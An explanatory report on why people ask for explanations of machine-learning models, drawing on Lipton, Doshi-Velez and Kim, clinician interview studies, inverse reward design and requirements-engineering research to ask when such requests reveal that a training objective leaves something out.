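# Requests for Explanation as Evidence of What Training Objectives Omit

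## What a training objective measures and why people ask for more

In machine learning, developers build computer programs, called models, by fitting them to examples instead of writing their rules by hand. Banks use models to estimate whether a borrower will repay, hospitals to estimate whether a patient will get worse, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Developers judge models mostly by how often their predictions are correct. Doctors, regulators, loan applicants and developers themselves often also want an explanation of how a model works or why it gave a particular answer. Researchers use the word *interpretability* for how well people can understand these things.

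Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, and Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, gave an influential answer to the question of why a system that scores well should also need explaining. They treated the request for an explanation as evidence. Someone who has seen a good score and still asks for reasons probably needs something that neither the training nor the tests measure, such as fairness, legality or reliable performance in a new place. In this report, an *omitted objective* is a need of this kind.

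### The average and the held-out score

Most of the models in question come from supervised learning. A developer collects past cases and records, for each one, the facts available beforehand (the input, *x*) and what turned out to be true (the label, *y*). In a hospital the input might be age, blood pressure and diagnosis, and the label whether the patient died within six months. A loss function then puts a cost on each possible mistake. The simplest one charges 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The learning algorithm searches a family of candidate functions for the one with the smallest average loss over the examples. Hardt and Recht (2021), in the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, call this average the *empirical risk*. Written out term by term, it is

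$$\text{average loss of } f = \frac{\ell(f(x_1), y_1) + \ell(f(x_2), y_2) + \dots + \ell(f(x_n), y_n)}{n}$$

where *f* is the candidate function, *ℓ* is the loss function and *n* is the number of examples. This is the training objective in its standard form. Developers rarely minimise the error rate itself, because finding its minimum is computationally intractable even for simple linear rules. They minimise a smoother stand-in and hope that the error rate falls along with it. Language models began from the same recipe, with the next fragment of a text as the label, which is why, as Moritz Hardt notes in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, nobody had to annotate the data.

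A low average error on examples the algorithm has already seen proves little, since a program could memorise them. Developers therefore hold back part of the data and compute the average error on it. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out when this score is a sound estimate of the error on new cases: the held-back cases must have played no part in building the model, they must be independent draws from one fixed population, and there must be enough of them. Even then, the score only estimates average error in that population, as measured by the chosen metric. Concluding that the model will do well elsewhere, or that using it will do any good, requires further premises.

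### What the average cannot register

Suppose a hospital tests two models on 1,000 held-out patients, of whom 900 speak the local language and 100 do not. Each model makes 50 mistakes, so each has an average loss of 0.05. Model A makes 45 of its mistakes among the 900 and 5 among the 100, a rate of 5 percent in both groups. Model B makes 20 among the 900 and 30 among the 100, which is about 2 percent for one group and 30 percent for the other. The averages are the same because the formula adds up losses without regard to which patients they come from. A developer could compute the error rate for each group separately, but only after thinking to divide the patients by language.

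Predictions can also change the outcomes they predict once people act on them. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) describe a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to reduce its use of palliative radiotherapy because of the side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth, then treats only the patients with the best outlook, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre now treats patients who gain nothing from it and denies it to those who would have benefited.

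In an invented example with 100 patients of each kind, 60 with slow tumours and 40 with fast ones survived six months when everyone received treatment. Under the new rule, 60 patients with slow tumours still survive, but only 20 with fast ones do. Twenty more people die, yet the model's score rises from 0.60 to about 0.71 on a common measure, the chance that it ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, counting ties as half. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can do harm and still keep or improve its score in a simple setting with one two-valued feature and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. Their simulations produced such cases without extreme treatment effects.

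The score also does not measure how well the model would work at a hospital with different equipment or treatment habits, because the held-out patients came from the same records as the training patients. A similar problem is well studied in image recognition. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by copying the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing models did about 11 to 14 percent worse on the copy, although their ranking stayed the same. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt generalises the finding, writing that rankings carry over from one dataset to another to a surprising degree but absolute scores do not. Stable rankings help researchers compare methods, but they are less useful to a hospital, which needs to know how often this model will be wrong on its own wards.

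### Lipton's mismatch

Lipton argues that anyone with a model's predictions and the true labels can compute a score for the model, even without understanding how it works. If a stakeholder (anyone who builds, uses, oversees, regulates or is affected by the system) has that score and still wants an interpretation, the score apparently leaves out something they care about. Lipton attributes this to a "mismatch between the formal objectives of supervised learning" and the real consequences of using the model.

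Hiring is the leading example. An employer wants an algorithm that finds productive people and does so ethically and legally. A developer can at least look for records of productivity to train on. But in the revised version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, Lipton asks how anyone would write a function that measures ethics or legality. With such a function, the developer might just add it to the objective and consider the problem solved.

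In the 2016 paper, Lipton first writes that one "might infer" unmeasured aims from a request for explanation, a cautious claim that is much easier to defend than the one he makes within a few lines of it, that interpretations serve aims which people struggle to formalise "in all cases".

Lipton identified five aims for interpretability in the research literature. Trust is the vaguest. If it means confidence that a model is accurate, a good enough score provides that without an interpretation. But people may also mean that they feel at ease with a model they understand, or that the model fails only where a human would also fail, so handing over control makes the results no worse. Causality is another aim because supervised models learn associations, while researchers would like clues about causes, as with smoking and lung cancer. Transferability means that a model still performs well when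 conditions change, including when its own use changes them. The standard example is a pneumonia model that rated asthmatics as low-risk. Borrowers can also change the conditions, for instance by getting higher credit limits, which improve their credit scores even if they spend the same amount as before.

The aim Lipton calls informativeness is easiest to see when a student asks an adviser where to submit a paper. The name of a conference answers the question, but the student can do little with the name alone. The last aim is fair and ethical decision-making. A model's high accuracy gives little assurance that its predictions of reoffending do not discriminate by race. To contest a decision, as European rules then in preparation seemed likely to allow, a person needs reasons precise enough to be shown false.

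Some of these five fit the mismatch claim better than others. Causal validity, robustness and fairness are properties of a system that average loss does not measure, whereas feeling at ease is a fact about the person who asks. Informativeness falls in between, since a model can be more or less useful to a decision-maker, but it is hard to say in advance what information would be useful.

### Doshi-Velez and Kim's incompleteness

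Doshi-Velez and Kim trace the need for interpretability to an "incompleteness in the problem formalization". The developers have not written down everything the system must do, so they cannot optimise or test for the missing requirements.

They distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position that combines several sensors may be uncertain, but engineers can quantify the uncertainty and reason with it. A statistician can likewise estimate the variance of a model trained on too few cases, and more data will reduce it. Incompleteness produces a bias that nobody has quantified. For example, more data of the same kind will not help a lender who has never specified what a fair loan decision is.

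Doshi-Velez and Kim give five scenarios in which this happens:

- **Scientific understanding.** The user wants knowledge, and nobody has a complete way of stating what knowledge is.
- **Safety.** A complex system such as a self-driving car can fail in more ways than its engineers can list, so they cannot test it from end to end.
- **Ethics.** A notion of fairness may be too abstract to encode, or a bias may appear that nobody thought to guard against.
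- **Mismatched objectives.** The algorithm optimises a proxy for the real goal, as when a clinical system aims at cholesterol control without considering whether patients will keep to the treatment.
- **Trade-offs.** Two well-defined aims, such as privacy and predictive quality, pull against each other.

Lipton's central idea is close to the fourth of these, so the incompleteness account covers more cases. The trade-off scenario is unlike the others on the list because both aims may be fully specified, but the developers lack an agreed rate for trading one for the other.

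Doshi-Velez and Kim also say that explanation is unnecessary when unacceptable results have no significant consequences, or when people have studied the problem well enough, and validated the system enough in real use, to trust it even though it is imperfect. Their examples of systems that run without explanation are ad servers, postal-code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. People may stop asking for explanations once a system has performed well for a long time, even if nobody has finished formalising its objective. A lack of requests therefore does not show that the objective is complete. Formalising a criterion can also reduce the demand for explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim observe that once researchers had formal definitions of fairness and privacy, rigorous work on both went ahead without any need for interpretability.

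In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretation could serve as a test where the criterion is unknown or poorly defined. One of their examples is natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Popular datasets for the task contained giveaways that let models answer correctly after seeing only one of the two sentences. Testing on held-out data with the same giveaways could not reveal this problem. However, researchers found it by experimenting with altered inputs, and Lee and colleagues concede that many current interpretations of a model's internals are too unstable to detect such problems. The example shows that scores can miss something important, but leaves open whether explanations would have caught it.

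### Asking the people who are supposed to want explanations

All of this assumes that people do ask for explanations. The title of Lipton's *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017) comes from a fictional researcher who insists that no doctor will accept a bare cancer diagnosis from a neural network. Lipton complained that researchers repeat versions of this line at every conference, but few have asked doctors what they want. Without an answer, nobody can tell whether a technique could meet the demand. For example, if people want a lending system that understands what a loan is, no explanation method will make a supervised model satisfy them.

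The habit has persisted. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found that only 128 of 18,254 papers on explainable AI, or 0.7 percent, tested their explanations on people. Their search relied on phrases such as "user evaluation" in titles and abstracts, so it must have missed some studies, but even a tenfold undercount would leave the share at 7 percent. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, still urge researchers to name their audience, because a clinician, an engineer and a policymaker can each act on different things.

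Some researchers have asked clinicians whether they want explanations from AI tools. Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025), in *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*, interviewed 23 clinicians in the UK about software that reads electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Most did not particularly want to know how an algorithm reached its answer, provided that high accuracy was certain. One emergency doctor, already overwhelmed with information, wanted "to know less". Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses in Australia, who said that explanations help with complex cases and while a tool is new, but matter less as staff get used to it. Both samples are small, and both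 studies asked largely about AI tools that the interviewees had not yet used in their work.

The doctor's acceptance depends on accuracy, which a held-out score cannot guarantee for a different ward or a different year. The electrocardiogram clinicians had little faith in the automated readings they already received, which one of them called "dangerous". Their concern sounds much like Doshi-Velez and Kim's validation condition. Many of them might be asking for proof of reliability when they ask for an explanation.

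### Transparent models and explanations after the fact

Lipton separates two things that people who ask for an explanation may receive. One is transparency, where a person can follow how the model works, and the other is post-hoc explanation, where a further procedure produces an account of a model that may remain opaque. A short list of rules can be transparent, but a list of thousands is not. Post-hoc explanations include heat maps of the pixels that most affected an answer, passages of text, and similar past cases. Much of their appeal is that they do not reduce the model's accuracy, but they may not be faithful to its computation. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) attributes this to standard training objectives, which reward only prediction. Lipton warned that developers who tune explanations to placate people may end up with plausible but misleading ones. A developer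 can thus satisfy a request for explanation without adding the missing goal to the training objective.

One question is whether a request for explanation is sound evidence that a training objective omits something, since people may also ask out of curiosity or because they feel they are owed reasons. Another is whether anyone can use such a request to name the missing objective, and then develop a test or change the training. Lipton thought that richer loss functions would help with some problems, but doubted that even a different kind of machine learning would remove the difficulty with fairness, where people struggle to say what success would be.

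## When a request for an explanation shows that an objective is incomplete

Lipton's inference goes from a person's request for an explanation to a gap in what the developers optimised or tested. It needs four premises to get there:

1. The request expresses a need that the person really has.
2. The person knows how well the model scored and believes the score holds for the cases at hand, but still has the need.
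3. The need concerns how the system behaves or what happens when people use it.
4. Neither the training objective nor any test measures the thing the person needs.

When all four premises hold, something is missing almost by definition, so any dispute has to be about the premises. None of them implies that an explanation would help. A request for an explanation could be good evidence of a missing objective even if no explanation would supply it, just as a patient who asks for antibiotics may well be ill but need some other treatment.

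### Testing the premises

People can ask about a system without needing anything from it. Doshi-Velez and Kim imagine a range of questions about self-driving cars. At one end, someone is generally curious about how the cars make decisions and may have no unmet need. At the other end, someone wants to know whether any of a list of sensor readings would send the car off the road by ten centimetres, and could run a test to find out. Between them, someone wants to know that the car drives safely in cities but cannot list every situation that matters. Lipton's inference fits this last person best. Interviews make these cases harder to tell apart, because people may say they want a feature in an imaginary tool that they would never use in a real one (hypothetical bias).

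Many people who ask for an explanation have never seen a score that applies to them. One intensive-care doctor whom Rahman and colleagues interviewed would trust a tool sooner if someone showed that it outperformed clinicians in the same type of hospital, with similar electronic systems. If the developer already has such results, it only needs to send them to the doctor. If nobody has run the study, the tests are incomplete, but the training objective may be adequate. Missing tests are a milder gap than the one Lipton had in mind, which concerned aims that people struggle to write down as a function.

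Some requests for explanation are about the world rather than the model. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) separates an explanation of how a model works from an explanation of how the world works. A nurse in Rahman and colleagues' study wanted an alert to name sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as the likely trigger instead of reporting a temperature or a heart rate. A developer could answer this question about the patient by building a system that suggests causes as well as predicting deterioration, and the nurse might then not care how either part worked.

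The fourth premise can fail too. A stakeholder may ask about something the developers have already measured, such as error rates by ethnic group, because nobody published the results. How likely this is depends on the kind of output. Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, distinguishes outputs by whether anyone can check them independently. A biopsy can show whether a model was right to call a mole cancerous. But no later event can confirm that a hiring model picked the best candidate, since someone it rejected might have done better, and hiring committees reasonably disagree about what makes a candidate good. Any label the developers train on stands in for a standard that nobody has settled. Other things being equal, a request about a hiring model is therefore better evidence of a missing objective than the same request about a mole classifier.

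### Other reasons for asking

A person may ask for an explanation for at least six reasons other than having spotted an aim that the developers failed to formalise.

| Why the person asks | What would satisfy the person | Is an objective missing? |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | A description of the method | No |
| Habit | Perhaps nothing; the question is routine | No |
| Cover for a decision | A record to show if someone complains | Not from the model, though responsibility may be unclear |
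| Distrust of a newcomer | Time and a good track record | Not necessarily |
| Lack of validation evidence | Results from the person's own setting | Yes, from the tests, if nobody has produced such results |
| A procedural claim | Reasons, and a way to contest the decision | None that better predictions would supply |

The evidence for these is uneven. A few of the UK clinicians whom Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues interviewed about electrocardiogram software valued explanations. Some of them said they were just curious because they had a personal interest in machine learning. Others wanted to know a tool's weaknesses, which is much closer to what Lipton had in mind. One wanted to give patients "some comfort" that their doctors understood the machines.

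Neither interview study offers direct evidence that people ask for explanations out of habit or to protect themselves from blame, though people might be reluctant to admit either motive. The closest evidence is a remark by a junior doctor in Australia, who described such tools as "bargaining chips" between clinical teams because colleagues will trust data in black and white over someone's gut feeling. A doctor in that position might want an explanation mainly to persuade colleagues.

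The same person can have several of these reasons at once. A new nurse may distrust an unfamiliar alert and also have noticed that it goes off too often after surgery.

### A worked example with invented figures

These rival causes weaken the inference, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a way to work out by how much. Let *O* be the hypothesis that a system omits something important, and *R* the event that someone makes a particular request. Then

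$$P(O \mid R) = \frac{P(R \mid O)\,P(O)}{P(R \mid O)\,P(O) + P(R \mid \text{not } O)\,P(\text{not } O)}$$

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 systems in use have objectives that omit something important, so the probability of an omission is 0.3 before any request. People make a vague request, such as "How does it work?", about 80 percent of the systems with an omission and 40 percent of those without, which is 240 and 280 systems respectively. The request therefore raises the probability of an omission to 240 in 520, or about 0.46, so an omission is still less likely than not.

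A specific request might be "Does it still work on scans from our portable machine?" Suppose this comes up for 30 percent of the 300 systems with an omission and 2 percent of the 700 others, or 90 systems and 14 systems. The probability of an omission given this request is then 90 in 104, or about 0.87. The specific request is much stronger evidence, even though it comes up for only a minority of the flawed systems, because it rarely comes up for the sound ones. If a hospital requires an explanation of every system it buys, the request is equally likely whether or not there is an omission, and the probability stays at 0.3.

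The absence of a vague request is more informative than the absence of a specific one, which reverses the pattern for requests that are made. If nobody makes the vague request, the probability that the objective is incomplete falls from 0.3 to about 0.13. If nobody makes the specific request, it falls only to about 0.23, because most omissions would not have prompted that request.

Several requests are stronger evidence than one only if people make them independently. Two independent vague requests would raise the probability that the objective is incomplete to about 0.63. If two doctors ask because the same training course taught them always to ask for an explanation, their requests provide little more evidence than one.

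The result also depends on the developer's prior probability for *O*. For a mature system with a prior of 0.05, the specific request raises the probability to only about 0.44. Every real system leaves something out, so if *O* means any omission at all, its prior is close to 1 and no request can raise it much. *O* must be defined more narrowly, for example as an omission serious enough to change whether or how people should use the system. Replacing the invented figures with real ones would require records of what people asked about many systems, including some whose faults were discovered later.

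### Inferring aims from objectives and choices

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) formalises a related inference. It considers a robot that maximises a reward function written by its designer, and treats that function as evidence of what the designer wants, rather than as the definition of it. In the paper's example, the robot must reach a pot of gold and should prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer never thought about lava, because the training environment had none. A robot that took the written reward literally would drive straight through lava.

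Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they had in mind:

$$P(\text{written reward} \mid \text{true reward}) \propto \exp\big(\beta \times \text{true value of the resulting behaviour in training}\big)$$

Here *β* represents how reliable the designer is. Lava made no difference in training, so the written reward is equally consistent with a true reward that treats lava as harmless and one that treats it as disastrous. The robot therefore remains uncertain about lava, and if it is also risk-averse, it goes around the lava.

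In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), Jeon and colleagues extend the idea from written rewards to human behaviour in general. They model a person as choosing from a set of options, where the probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with its reward. Someone who pushes a robot's arm aside, or switches the robot off, has chosen that over leaving it alone. The robot can infer which rewards would make that choice sensible, provided it has the set of options and the robot behaviour each one corresponds to.

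Neither paper deals with requests for explanation, but the method might extend to them. A doctor who receives an alert can accept it, overrule it or ask for the reasons. Asking takes time away from patients in an emergency department, so a doctor who asks there probably thinks something is at stake. The same question from a visitor to a product demonstration would be weak evidence, because the visitor loses nothing by asking.

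It is hard to infer from a request for an explanation what the system should have done. A push on a robot's arm shows roughly where the arm should have gone, but a doctor's request for reasons shows only that the doctor preferred asking to accepting the alert unexplained. A program that assumed people ask only when a system falls short would also mistake curiosity for a complaint. Inverse reward design implies that a written objective is least informative about cases unlike the ones its designers had in mind, so a request about a new scanner or a new group of patients deserves more weight than one about the cases the developers trained on.

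### Whether the clinicians wanted explanations or proof

Guaranteed accuracy would have been enough for most of the electrocardiogram clinicians, although a simple reading of Lipton suggests that professionals who ask for explanations want something besides accuracy. One junior doctor recalled a monitor that reported a STEMI, a severe kind of heart attack, on a trace where the doctor could see no sign of one, and said, "I was terrified." An explanation might have helped, but so would knowing how often the monitor raised false alarms.

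The interviewers, however, defined explainability strictly, as people's ability to comprehend fully every step by which an algorithm produces its output. A busy doctor can turn that down and still want a less complete explanation. The same clinicians liked pictures that marked the part of the trace the software had used. A trainee anaesthetist said that the highlighting "automatically adds weight" to the conclusion. That is also a reason to be careful with highlighting, since it may add just as much weight to a wrong conclusion.

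Rahman and colleagues tested attitudes to explanations more directly by showing their 14 doctors and nurses a prototype that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, when a patient's condition will trigger a hospital's early-warning score. Each prediction came with two explanations, produced by different methods, which disagreed about the factors behind the alert or their order of importance. The clinicians mostly didn't mind as long as the alert itself was right. A senior nurse would take an alert seriously even if the explanation was "not that great", and then work out what was wrong with the patient.

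Rahman and colleagues' conclusion that familiarity reduces the need for explanations is plausible, but they spoke to each person only once and did not follow anyone over time. They also showed only correct alerts, so the study provides little evidence about wrong alerts, where a good explanation could do the most to protect a patient.

Many of these requests probably stood in for missing validation. Eleven of the 14 clinicians connected their trust to repeated use, consistent performance and the outcomes they saw, and nine mentioned evidence and clinical usefulness. But high accuracy alone would not give them everything they wanted. Six wanted the tool to show how certain its predictions were and where they might be biased. Developers can test that certainty by checking whether about 70 percent of patients given a 70 percent risk of deterioration do deteriorate. Nine wanted the tool to use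 information beyond vital signs, such as a patient's medical history.

An experiment could settle more of this than further interviews would. Researchers could give some wards a tool with its local validation results and other wards the tool alone, then count the requests for explanation in each. If requests nearly stopped on the wards with the results, that would suggest people had lacked validation. But people sometimes stop asking because they have stopped checking, as experiments on how people rely on AI advice suggest.

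### Meeting the need directly

Several philosophers accept that requests for explanation point to real needs but think that explanations are often the wrong way to meet them. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, sets out their arguments before disputing them. One of them, Maya Krishnan, considers three reasons for wanting an explanation. The first is that a decision-maker may want to be justified in acting on an output, but Krishnan argues that a sufficiently reliable process provides justification by itself. The second is concern about discrimination, which Krishnan thinks the distribution of outcomes across groups can reveal and existing techniques can correct without anyone understanding how the model works. The third is that a doctor who disagrees with the model may wonder how to combine the two judgements, and Krishnan thinks it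 is enough to know which features the model used.

The reply about discrimination is the strongest of the three. In the earlier example of two hospital models with equal average error, counting mistakes by language group was enough to find the worse one. The reply about disagreement is weaker because, as Buijsman points out, experiments have found that showing people which features mattered does little or nothing to improve their decisions.

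Alex John London notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and argues that patients would have gained nothing if doctors had waited for an explanation. Choosing a simple model over a more accurate opaque one means missed diagnoses and needless tests. London calls it "a lethal prejudice" to have a blanket preference for simpler models without assurance of some offsetting benefit.

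Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard answer in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* that the benefit to patients depends on what doctors do with a model's output, and that technical accuracy does not determine this. They cite interviews in which some pathologists wanted an AI tool to point out suspicious regions for them to examine, and did not mind if it was somewhat inaccurate. These pathologists might get more from a less accurate tool that they understood. Hatherley and colleagues add that even if doctors' preference for such tools is only a prejudice, designers have a reason to respect it, because a tool cannot help patients if doctors refuse to use it.

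The comparison with aspirin has another weakness. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, argues that findings about a model's performance do not carry over to new places the way findings from drug trials do. London also assumes that accuracy and simplicity conflict, but Buijsman notes that empirical studies have not found a clear trade-off between them.

Some defenders of opaque models also argue that human experts are opaque. One of the electrocardiogram clinicians described relying on "a bit of instinct and gut". Lipton finds this argument unconvincing because people can explain much of what they do by referring to how the world works. He says it would be hard to find anyone who claims that humans cannot explain their actions but never asks another person for an explanation.

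Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma hold that doctors may rely on an opaque system if the process behind it is reliable, which requires more than a good score. Buijsman gives the example of a system that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. Even if it did well on a technical test, it would fail Durán and Jongsma's standard, because expert knowledge suggests that facial structure is not a reliable sign of criminality. Their position is therefore less opposed to Lipton's than it first appears. Someone who questions the face-rating system despite its score is asking about something the score doesn't measure, and Durán and Jongsma would answer with expert knowledge instead of an account of the system's internal workings.

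### Reasons owed to the person affected

None of this helps with people who would want reasons even if every decision were right. Defendants have a claim to speak and present evidence at their own trial, even if the court could reach the correct verdict without hearing them. Buijsman reports that Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on a similar interest, which she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to know a system's rules to pursue their goals within it, and they need reasons afterwards to hold someone to account for mistakes or unfairness. Some laws make such claims enforceable.

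A request for an explanation can be justified without showing that the model's training objective is incomplete. Suppose someone complains after a bank refuses them a loan, and the developers respond by retraining the model with a fairness constraint. The new model may be better, but the applicant still has no reasons for the refusal and no way to contest it. Those were missing from the bank's decision process, and no change to the model's predictions could have provided them.

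Buijsman thinks such claims also affect outcomes. A person may agree with all the facts in a file and dispute only the reasoning, but they need to know the reasoning to do so. If nobody can challenge it, mistakes persist and later decisions are worse. A published account of the system's goals, error rates and known biases would let people object to the system as a whole, but it would be much less useful to someone who accepts the system in general and thinks it got one case wrong.

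Robbins argues that attaching an explanation method to the opaque model and giving its output to the applicant has no ethical value. These methods use further calculations to estimate which inputs mattered, and nobody can check the estimate against how the model actually reached its output. Robbins compares this to judging a translation from a language one cannot read. A manager about to dismiss an employee whom a model rated "very bad" needs to examine the considerations behind the rating, and cannot do so from an account that nobody can verify.

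Buijsman's solution is to rearrange the work so that people never need the opaque model's reasons. He describes a health insurer whose system scores incoming claims and automatically pays those with high enough scores. The rest go to employees, who assess them without AI and can say why they rejected a claim. People whose claims the system paid have nothing to contest. This arrangement satisfies the procedural claim where it matters most. It does not explain to someone why the system sent their claim for a slower assessment instead of paying at once, although being made to wait is usually a smaller grievance than being refused. The procedural argument would still apply if an opaque system produced better results despite the difficulties people have in working with it, but Buijsman concedes that the argument from outcomes would then give no reason to reject the system.

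### Omissions nobody thought to list

Krishnan's approach depends on someone identifying the need first, as happened in the comparison by language group. *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), an earlier version of the paper cited above, argues for models that people can read directly. One benefit is that readers notice problems they were not looking for.

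Rudin's best evidence comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data included free-text repair tickets, inspection reports and cable records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 percent. The team improved performance significantly by reading the models, correcting the data and trying again. This also exposed false assumptions about how the data was generated. No second team did the same work with opaque models, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from being able to read the models and how much from looking at the data so closely.

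A second case involves COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will reoffend. Its estimate does not depend on how serious the current charge is. Judges are supposed to allow for that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know this. Rudin compares COMPAS with a three-rule model that was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. A judge who reads these rules can see that they leave out the current charge, even if the judge had not thought to ask about it.

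Rudin's third case supports the argument less well. Researchers found that a neural network for reading chest X-rays was responding to the word "portable" printed on the image. Hospital staff tend to use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move, so the word can help predict disease without any examination of the lungs. Rudin writes that an interpretable model would have made this impossible to miss, but the researchers noticed it in an opaque network, and Rudin allows that an explanation added afterwards would also have revealed it. The case shows that it is useful to look inside a model or experiment with it, but not that the model must be interpretable.

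Rudin objects that explanations added afterwards can be wrong about the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases. It can also match the predictions while misdescribing how the model reached them. For example, a model that predicts reoffending may use age and criminal history but not race. Because these factors are correlated with race, an explanation method could report that the model predicted an arrest because the person is black. A reader would infer that the developers had failed to exclude race, when they had excluded it and any real problem lay in the effects of the other two factors. Unfaithful answers to requests for explanation can thus lead developers to the wrong omission. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, a reply in the Hastings Center Report, argues that even approximate explanations can help people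 understand how a system behaves and make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate.

Readable models can also mislead. Lipton gives the example of a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If the model predicts flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the other inputs include old age, infancy and weak immunity. A reader who sees a positive weight might conclude that vaccines cause flu, when the weight only reflects that vulnerable people are more likely to get vaccinated.

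Grote holds that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work well in new places. In principle, developers could train an opaque model on data so varied that no later case would be unfamiliar, or remove every misleading clue from the data. Neither approach is likely to succeed alone in medicine, where privacy rules keep datasets small and images contain too many possible clues to remove. In one study that Grote cites, models that detected Covid-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy had often relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders.

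## How to collect requests for explanation

How much a request reveals about a missing objective depends on details that are easy to lose, such as who made the request and what that person already knew. If a hospital summarizes its notes as "clinicians want explainability", for example, readers can't tell whether one nurse asked about one alert or twenty doctors ticked a box on a form.

Most of the evidence on how to collect requests comes from requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that works out what a system must do. Its researchers call the systematic collection of people's needs *elicitation*, and they define an *explanation need* as a gap in someone's knowledge of a system that the person wants to close. Much of their work concerns ordinary software such as messaging apps, so it is better evidence of how people express such needs than of what they need from a learned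 model. A sensible order is to choose the people and then a method, show them a concrete case, record what they say, and then classify it.

### Whom to ask

Product teams often rely on designers to know what users want. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, interviewed 20 design practitioners at IBM about what the users of their AI products wanted to know. As a prompt they used an *XAI question bank* (XAI is short for explainable AI), a list of typical questions in nine categories:

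- what data the system learned from
- what kind of output it gives
- how well it performs
- how it works overall
- why it gave this answer
- why it did not give another answer
- what it would do if the input changed
- what would have to change to get a different answer
- what could change without affecting the answer

Liao and colleagues derived most of the list from the questions that existing explanation techniques can answer. The interviews produced 170 user questions, and 46 fell outside the nine categories. The researchers set aside 22 that did not apply to AI products in general and drew five new types of question from the rest. Some of these types were about how the system would change over time.

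Liao and colleagues acknowledge that designers are still only a stand-in for users. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues, 2023) reports on a study of 12 art historians who each spent about 25 minutes searching museum collections with an AI image-retrieval system. They thought aloud as they worked, and nobody encouraged them to ask for explanations. They raised 11 questions that were not in the question bank, which had grown to 49 by then. They wanted to know which museum a picture came from and how many pictures the system could show, and they often asked who had made the system.

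Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 industry practitioners for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* and found that interpretability work often involves people in different roles comparing how they think a model works, partly to build trust between colleagues. A data scientist who asks for an explanation may therefore be checking a colleague's assumptions as much as the model.

The people easiest to leave out are those who never use a system but are affected by it, such as a patient whose risk score a nurse reads or an applicant whose file a bank's model rejects. Neither the IBM interviews nor the sessions with art historians included anyone like this. Developers can look for these people where they already complain, such as in appeals, letters and helpline calls. They cannot comment on screens they have never seen, so an interviewer has to start with what happened to them,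 such as a refusal or an unexplained delay.

### Interviews, focus groups and surveys

In *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?* (2025), Klünder and colleagues compared three methods on the same software, a web-based personnel system at a large German IT consultancy. They ran two focus groups of six people each, 18 individual interviews and an online survey with 188 usable responses.

They also tested whether it helps to show people a taxonomy, a list of the kinds of need they might have. The taxonomy, from *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems* (Droste, Deters and colleagues, 2024), has five main categories: interaction (how to do something with the software), system behaviour (why it does what it does), domain knowledge (what its terms and elements mean), privacy and security, and the user interface. One focus group and nine interviewees saw the taxonomy before naming any needs.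 The other focus group, the other nine interviewees and everyone in the survey answered open questions first, then saw the taxonomy and could add to their answers.

| Method | Taxonomy | People | Distinct needs | Per person | Per person-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus group | Not yet shown | 6 | 19 | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| Focus group | Shown first | 6 | 23 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Focus group | Shown late | 6 | 27 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
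| Interviews | Not yet shown | 9 | 96 | 10.7 | 12.7 |
| Interviews | Shown first | 9 | 105 | 11.7 | 10.1 |
| Interviews | Shown late | 9 | 133 | 14.8 | 11.5 |
| Survey | Not yet shown | 188 | 327 | 1.7 | 9.2 |
| Survey | Shown late | 188 | 364 | 1.9 | 9.3 |

The "not yet shown" and "shown late" rows describe the same people at two points in a session. Each distinct need counts once, no matter how many people mention it. Person-hours include the interviewer's or moderator's time.

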